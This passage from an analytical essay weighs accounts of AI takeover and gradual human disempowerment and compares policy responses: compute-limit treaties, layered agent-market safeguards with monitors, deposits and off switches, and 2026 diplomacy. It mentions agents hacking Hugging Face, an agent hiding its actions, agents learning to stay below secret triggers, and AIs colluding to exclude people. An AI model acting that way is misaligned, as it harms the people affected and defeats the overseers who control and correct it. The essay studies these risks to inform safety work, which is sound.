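1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.

The limit Gwern described for human approval applies here too. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the work as a whole would go only about 2.2 times as fast (1/0.45). The staff figures come from informal polls, so they may also be too high.

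Computing power could be another limit. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of what looks like better software may depend on having more chips. If so, a company could not improve nearly as fast through software alone. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this counts against an explosion driven only by software, but expects the effect to be small. He thinks companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, often enough that growth in computing power would not distort the results much.

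METR did not find significant limits that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the following year, but its researchers changed their minds several times as they got more information and were not confident in this conclusion. A decisive lead of the kind the classic argument describes remains possible even though the race is close, but the evidence does not yet make one likely.

### Which decisions people still make

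Influence is harder to measure than capability. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports one of the most widely quoted figures. Claude's share of the code passed 90% in September 2026.

A better measure is who decides what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding assistant between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. These findings are moderate evidence for Drexler's expectation that people will keep setting the aims, at least in software development. The evidence is limited because it comes from a company that sells the assistant, and from sessions in which someone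 was present to give instructions.

The most ambitious users are letting AI work for longer on its own. Anthropic also measured how long Claude works before it hands control back to the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in 1,000 of these turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while most others stayed about the same length. Averages can therefore hide a change that begins with a few expert users. This slightly favours the gradual account, although a longer turn may only mean that the user chose a larger task.

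That account depends most on whether people can take work back from AI. A programmer who dislikes Claude's code can still rewrite it, given the time and a memory of how to do it. This gets harder as a team comes to depend on AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Losing the agents would be painful, but the team could still do research, as it could after losing 40% of its staff.

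Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 100,000. If that company gave up its AI and its people worked at an ordinary pace, its output would fall by 99.9%. No law or hostile AI would stop it from going back, but it could not survive as the same business if it did. Its customers might also have nowhere else to go if other companies had made the same change. Delegation can therefore become irreversible in practice even though people keep every formal power to end it.

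People should find it easier to keep control of some decisions than others. Anthropic notes that even a self-improving AI could not hold elections sooner than a constitution allows. Voters can take back authority at each election if officials still obey the result.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect the share of national income paid for labour to fall towards zero if AI replaces workers. In the United States, this share has been around 60% for over a century. They call the milder result "relative disempowerment", in which people may become richer but have less say in what the economy produces. In the more extreme case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and other resources, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

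The gradual account predicts that investment in skills will fall before many jobs disappear. Students and employers have less reason to invest in learning a job if they think AI will soon do it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people gives employers a further reason to automate. A fall in training for work that people still do better than AI would be stronger evidence for the account than a rise in AI use, because it would show people giving up the skills they would need to reverse course. A fall in wages as a share of income would also support the account, but would not show who had gained the influence that workers lost. The owners of AI companies might have gained most of it, as Davidson expects.

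### Has competition weakened safety?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow the improvement of AI models. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support. Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei.

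The chief executives were reacting partly to risks they expected to face later. This gives some support to Jedlička's argument in *Why do we need social singularity?* that expectations about AI can change its course. It counts somewhat against versions of the gradual account in which nobody influential objects until it is too late.

The companies' next actions fit Critch's account better. They continued to launch products in October. One of these, Claude Haiku 5.5, was a cheap model, so its release is weak evidence of a race to build the most capable system. Anthropic finished training another unreleased model in September or October, which is stronger evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also wrote in its securities filing that the call for a slower pace "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Some critics called the chief executives' informal agreement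 a cartel, the sort of objection Critch expected to make cooperation harder.

Despite competition, AI companies have taken some safety measures that could put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, which had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, to approved customers. OpenAI also published its prediction scores, even though this gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress, and Microsoft and Anthropic then published theirs. The staff time that OpenAI recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September. It grew faster after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, so at least one warning was followed by a practical response.

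These examples are moderate evidence against the strongest form of Critch's claim, in which any company that holds back must quickly give way to its rivals. But restricting one product or publishing a graph is a much smaller sacrifice than letting a competitor take the lead. The companies have shown that they can cooperate on information and some safeguards, but not yet on how fast they develop AI.

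Secrecy is harder to classify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company removed so much from METR's report because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Withholding them may slow the race, but it also makes its pace harder for the public to judge.

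METR and Anthropic also disagreed about whether a warning had already arrived. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement modestly favours the gradual account, which predicts that experts will disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. It is not clear evidence that competition influenced Anthropic's judgement, because the acceleration in R&D was hard to measure.

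A clearer test would come if a company had a more capable model ready, believed its safeguards were inadequate, and saw a rival about to release a similar model. If it and other companies repeatedly released models under these conditions, that would strongly support Critch's account. If the company and its rivals all waited, the case for treating competition as an unstoppable process would be much weaker.

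## How research and policy priorities change under each account

A company that fears its next model is dangerous can delay it, improve its safeguards or propose a joint delay to its rivals. Governments and research funders face similar choices, and their priorities should depend on which account of the danger is right.

### A halt until alignment is solved

Yudkowsky and Soares would put a halt first. In their online supplement *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, they advise against smaller first steps that would only keep the option of a halt open, because they doubt that the danger will become much clearer before it is too late. They also want a stricter treaty than the one against the spread of nuclear weapons. That treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. If one misaligned superintelligence could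 kill everyone, a treaty against it can't allow any exceptions.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, has drafted a similar agreement that would begin with the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains how it would limit the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^22 | Developers report the run and inspectors monitor it |
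| More than 10^23 | No further training of an existing model |
| More than 10^24 | No training of any kind |

By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations each, starting with GPT-4. The highest limit is therefore less than a tenth of the number used for GPT-4.

Countries would also move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, to monitored sites. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. Anyone who hid a small cluster would make slow progress unless better algorithms got more out of each operation, so the agreement also restricts research into more efficient training.

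If sanctions failed, countries could attack facilities that were developing superintelligence. That may be acceptable if the alternative is probably extinction. If the main danger is a slow loss of influence, a halt would give people time, but they would still have to work out how to use it, and two governments would gain a great deal of authority over everyone else.

### Bounded tasks and stronger defences

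Drexler would put bounded tasks and independent checks first, and would use AI to make computers and countries harder to attack. A halt would hinder this work. MIRI's agreement permits narrow uses such as medical diagnosis, but developers now build many narrow services by adapting large general models, and its limits would stop them from training better general models.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler also argues that abundance should make countries less willing to gamble on winning a race. Suppose a country has half the world's resources and values each doubling of its resources equally. If AI makes the world a thousand times richer and the country keeps its half, it gains

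ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 units of utility.

Taking 90% instead of 50% would add only ln(1.8) ≈ 0.6. A race might destroy the growth and leave the country where it is today, so racing is worthwhile only if the chance of this is below 0.6/7.5, or about 8%.

This calculation leaves out fear of attack. A country may race because a richer rival could conquer it, and Drexler accepts that abundance does not solve this problem. He proposes "structured transparency", which would let rivals check specific facts without seeing everything. For example, software could answer an inspector's approved questions about a data centre and remove trade secrets from the answers. He also wants countries to use AI to deploy defensive systems on such a scale that attacking becomes pointless. Analysts can prepare these plans now, before any leader asks for them.

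### Bargaining and mutual governance

Critch's account makes cooperation the top priority. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Allan Dafoe and colleagues, 2020) divides the skills that cooperation requires into understanding others, communicating with them, making credible commitments and building institutions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of AIs can fail. Agents with the same aim may fail to coordinate, agents with different aims may fight, and agents that should compete may collude.

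Critch recognised early that helping AIs to cooperate could also help them to collude. In 2020, Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten research areas out of 10. These are five of them:

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: explaining how a model reaches its outputs | 8 | 6 | 2 |
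| Accountability for AI and its makers | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice: combining many people's preferences | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Training several AIs together | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Learning a person's preferences | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The scores are admittedly subjective. Training several AIs together scores low because companies would mostly use it to run fleets of fast-moving machines, which might learn to cooperate with each other and exclude people. The high-scoring areas mostly help people understand AIs, hold someone responsible for them or make decisions together.

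Critch also explains how technical research can make regulation possible. If nobody knows how to build an AI that meets a proposed rule, companies can tell lawmakers that compliance is impossible. That excuse is much weaker once researchers have published a working method. Critch therefore advises computer scientists to guess what governments will want in 10 to 30 years and start working on it early.

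### Measuring and protecting human influence

Kulveit and colleagues want to know how much influence people are losing, which ordinary statistics do not show. They suggest measuring AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI mostly makes, how much money it spends unsupervised, how much popular culture it produces and how complicated laws have become. Such measures would need careful design, because a manager who approves every AI proposal within seconds is formally in charge but has little influence.

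Kulveit and colleagues also propose measures that would limit AI directly. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AIs may own, and tax AI revenue to support people and the work they do. The researchers regard these measures as stopgaps because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more profit it forbids.

Kulveit and colleagues also want to strengthen human influence with faster democratic processes, laws that people can understand, better forecasting tools and AI delegates that argue for individuals. But a remedy in one area can cause problems in another. If most citizens depend on payments funded by a tax on AI, the state gains power over them that it lacked when it depended on their taxes. Giving citizens shares in AI companies might reduce this dependence, although a government could still confiscate the shares. Kulveit and colleagues admit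 that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, so much of what they recommend is research.

### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for a world of many interacting agents. They designed it for patchwork AGI but think it would also help with several AGIs. It has four layers:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
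| Market design | Make harm unprofitable and stop it spreading | Controlled access to the outside world, deposits, automatic pauses |
| Baseline agent safety | Keep unreliable agents out of the market | Alignment, resistance to manipulation, a working off switch |
| Monitoring and oversight | Find dangers that nobody anticipated | Live tracking, simulated attacks, investigations after incidents |
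| Regulation | Bring in outside authority | Liability, insurance, limits on monopoly, international standards |

An AI agent that handled a company's payments, for example, would need a digital identity tied to a legal owner, a certificate showing that it had passed safety tests, and a deposit that it would lose if it cheated. If cheating would bring in $1,000 and overseers catch one cheat in ten, the deposit has to exceed $10,000 to remove the incentive. An independent AI judge could check the finished work before the payment goes through.

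Agents would also pay for harm they cause indirectly. For example, one that filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because it would make searches slower and less accurate for everyone. If trading between agents suddenly accelerated, the market could raise costs, slow particular agents or pause all non-essential activity. Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of the triggers secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

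An off switch is harder to build for a network of agents than for a single agent. An agent in a network may have passed parts of its job to other agents, so stopping it does little unless overseers can find and stop them too.

The layers work best if they fail for different reasons. If each misses 20% of dangerous actions independently, only 0.16% (0.2^4) get past all four. But suppose the agents, judges and monitors share a base model, and 5% of dangerous actions exploit a flaw in it that causes every layer to miss them. Then more than 5% get through, about 30 times as many. Using different models for different layers would therefore be worth some extra expense.

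Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so agents without them could drive the rest out of the market. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for certified agents, but concede that risks are often hard to estimate in advance. Where customers don't bear the harm, a legal requirement seems more reliable than a voluntary certificate.

### Concentrate development or spread it out?

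Much of this advice conflicts over how many organisations should build advanced AI. A single project has no rivals, so it can take its time over alignment, but whoever controls it may become impossible to restrain. Multiple projects can restrain one another, but they may race, and any of them could make a fatal mistake.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose there are N developers. Each has a chance r of causing a catastrophic accident and a chance a of trying to seize power, and a seizure succeeds only if every developer joins in. If all these events are independent,

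total risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N × (1 − a^N).

| Developers | Risk if r = 5% and a = 20% | Risk if r = 20% and a = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 13% | 36% |
| 3 | 15% | 49% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |

In the model, two developers are safest if abuse of power is the greater danger, and one is safest if accidents are. The model understates the case for a single project because racing between developers would probably raise r, the accident risk. It also leaves out war between developers. But it shows why someone who fears misaligned AI and someone who fears dictators can give opposite advice even if they agree about how the world works.

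Governments could try to combine the advantages by sharing control of one project. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, and several research institutes have proposed that countries pool computing power, data and talent (Paris Peace Forum, 2025). They present this as a response to the concentration of AI in a few hands, although it would also concentrate development.

The voting rules of such a project would matter as much as its size. MIRI would start with a council of the United States and China that acts only when both agree. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* instead proposes 15 members, who would take most decisions by majority vote. Neither country could easily use a two-country council for its own ends, but either could stop it from acting. Majority voting would allow action over a member's objection, which would help if that member were cheating but would be dangerous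 if the majority abused its power.

Tomašev and colleagues face the same problem on a smaller scale. Their market needs central registries, monitors and off switches, and a person or AI that gained control of these could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. They call for overseers to be accountable and incorruptible but do not explain how to achieve this.

### Alignment or coordination?

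Funders must also choose between work on helping developers align AI and work on helping companies and governments coordinate. The value of each depends on whether a catastrophe requires both alignment and coordination to fail, or only one. Shah and Critch thought the catastrophes in the stories they discussed in 2021 required both failures.

| | Catastrophe needs both failures | Either failure is enough |
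|---|---|---|
| No extra work | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 |
| Halve the chance of misalignment | 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 | 1 − 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.575 |
| Halve the chance of coordination failure | 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 | 1 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.475 |

If a catastrophe requires both failures, halving the chance of either one reduces the risk by the same amount. If either failure is enough, halving the chance of coordination failure reduces the risk more, because it was the more likely of the two.

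The two risks may not be equally easy to halve, though. Suppose that the same budget could halve the chance of misalignment but cut the chance of coordination failure by only a tenth, to 0.45. Alignment would then be the better choice whether a catastrophe needs both failures or only one. If either failure is enough, the risk of catastrophe would be 0.575 after spending on alignment and 0.615 after spending on coordination. If both are needed, the figures would be 0.075 and 0.135.

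The relative neglect of a smaller field is a reason to add people to it. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment and 100 on coordination, and each doubling of a field cuts its chance of failure by 10%. Adding 100 people to coordination would double the field and so cut its chance of failure by 10%, while adding them to alignment would cut that field's chance of failure by only about 1.4%.

Critch argued in 2021 that companies already want AIs that follow instructions, so they will pay for alignment, while few people are paid to work out how companies and countries could govern one another. Christiano was not persuaded, partly because the companies in Critch's story try to align their systems and fail. He also doubted that the technical work Critch favoured would help much, and preferred research on how existing institutions cooperate. Shah guessed that alignment was a slightly better choice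 for technical researchers at the time, but thought a researcher's interest in the subject mattered more.

The calculation also assumes the failures are independent, which they probably aren't. A deal that slows a race gives developers more time to align their systems. If halving the chance of coordination failure also cut the chance of misalignment to 0.2, the risk when either failure is enough would fall to 0.4. This is a good argument for coordination even if misalignment is the main danger.

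### Could aligned AIs do the cooperation research?

Some people doubt that cooperation research needs to happen now. Shulman argued that aligned AIs could do the technical research once they were capable enough, and that the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, among the people developing AI.

The usual reply is that companies may give up control and countries may make dangerous threats before AIs are good enough to help. Suppose people would need ten years to develop a reliable way to verify treaties, and that in three years AIs will be able to do such research ten times as fast. If people start now, the AIs will have seven years' worth of work left and finish it in about eight months. If people wait, the AIs will need a year, so starting now saves less than four months. But if AIs only double the speed of research, starting now saves 18 months, during which a country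 could make commitments that are hard to reverse.

Timing is therefore a strong argument for starting some kinds of work now, but a weak one for others. AIs could quickly produce theorems about bargaining, but they could do much less to speed up building inspection sites, passing laws or getting rivals to trust a procedure, which takes years. Leaders also need a way to test whether an AI negotiates well before they rely on it, and researchers could build such tests now. Shulman's objection counts mainly against abstract research on groups of AIs, and his point about earlier problems between people is a reason to start work on agreements early.

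### Diplomacy in 2026

Recent diplomacy includes some of what each account recommends. In November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together governments and AI companies to launch the Paris Call. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to disclose known risks, let independent experts evaluate their models and create ways to shut the models down. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and have promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. The evaluations will cover loss of control as well as misuse.

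These promises resemble the last three layers of Tomašev and colleagues' plan. They include no rules for agent markets and no limits on training, so they are far from a halt. The French statement also has no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The Next Web reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. If Critch is right about competition, voluntary promises will weaken as long as such important rivals have not signed.

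Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

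Most of this addresses accidents and misuse. Burnham also says elected governments should shape AI's future, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues want. But none of the four aims protects people's bargaining power once AI does their work.

The schedule is a more immediate weakness. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the summit to 27–28 November 2027. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation implies that AI would already be leading Anthropic's research by then. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute finds no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham himself said the world could not wait for the summit. IBTimes UK also reports that Amodei wants legislation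 to include measures to manage the pace of frontier development, which would go further than Burnham's four aims.

Any serious limit on the race would need both the United States and China. MIRI suggests starting with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. The two countries would then set up secure lines between officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each could verify. In September 2026, Axios reported that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents, which looks like part of the second stage.

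American policy has been hard to predict. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes a September post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, he said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were necessary but gave no details. The talks modestly support Shulman's view that a few powerful leaders can discuss a shared danger, but they are not yet evidence that those leaders will accept a limit that requires them to give something up.

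### Measures that help under every account

Some measures, such as prompt incident reporting, are useful under every account, so nobody has to settle which account is right before adopting them. A report that an agent hid its actions could strengthen the case for a halt, help designers improve their checks, warn rival companies of a shared danger, and show the public how much people have already delegated to AI agents. Whistleblower protection makes such reports more likely when a company would prefer to stay silent.

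Ways to verify what others are doing are even more widely useful. A halt fails if countries can hide training runs, and Drexler's defensive agreements fail if they can hide weapons. Companies that want to slow down together need proof that their rivals have slowed down. Verification tools could also support spying or protect a monopoly, so research on how to reveal only the necessary facts deserves as much attention as research on inspection.

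Off switches are worth having but vary in value. A superintelligence might prevent anyone from using one, and a government that can't collect taxes or run hospitals without AI would hesitate to switch it off. Hospitals, banks and tax offices could reduce this dependence by regularly practising essential work without AI.

Independent testing also helps under every account, provided that testers examine groups of agents and the organisations that use them as well as single models. This testing takes money and skilled staff. According to the Associated Press, the American government's AI testing institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.
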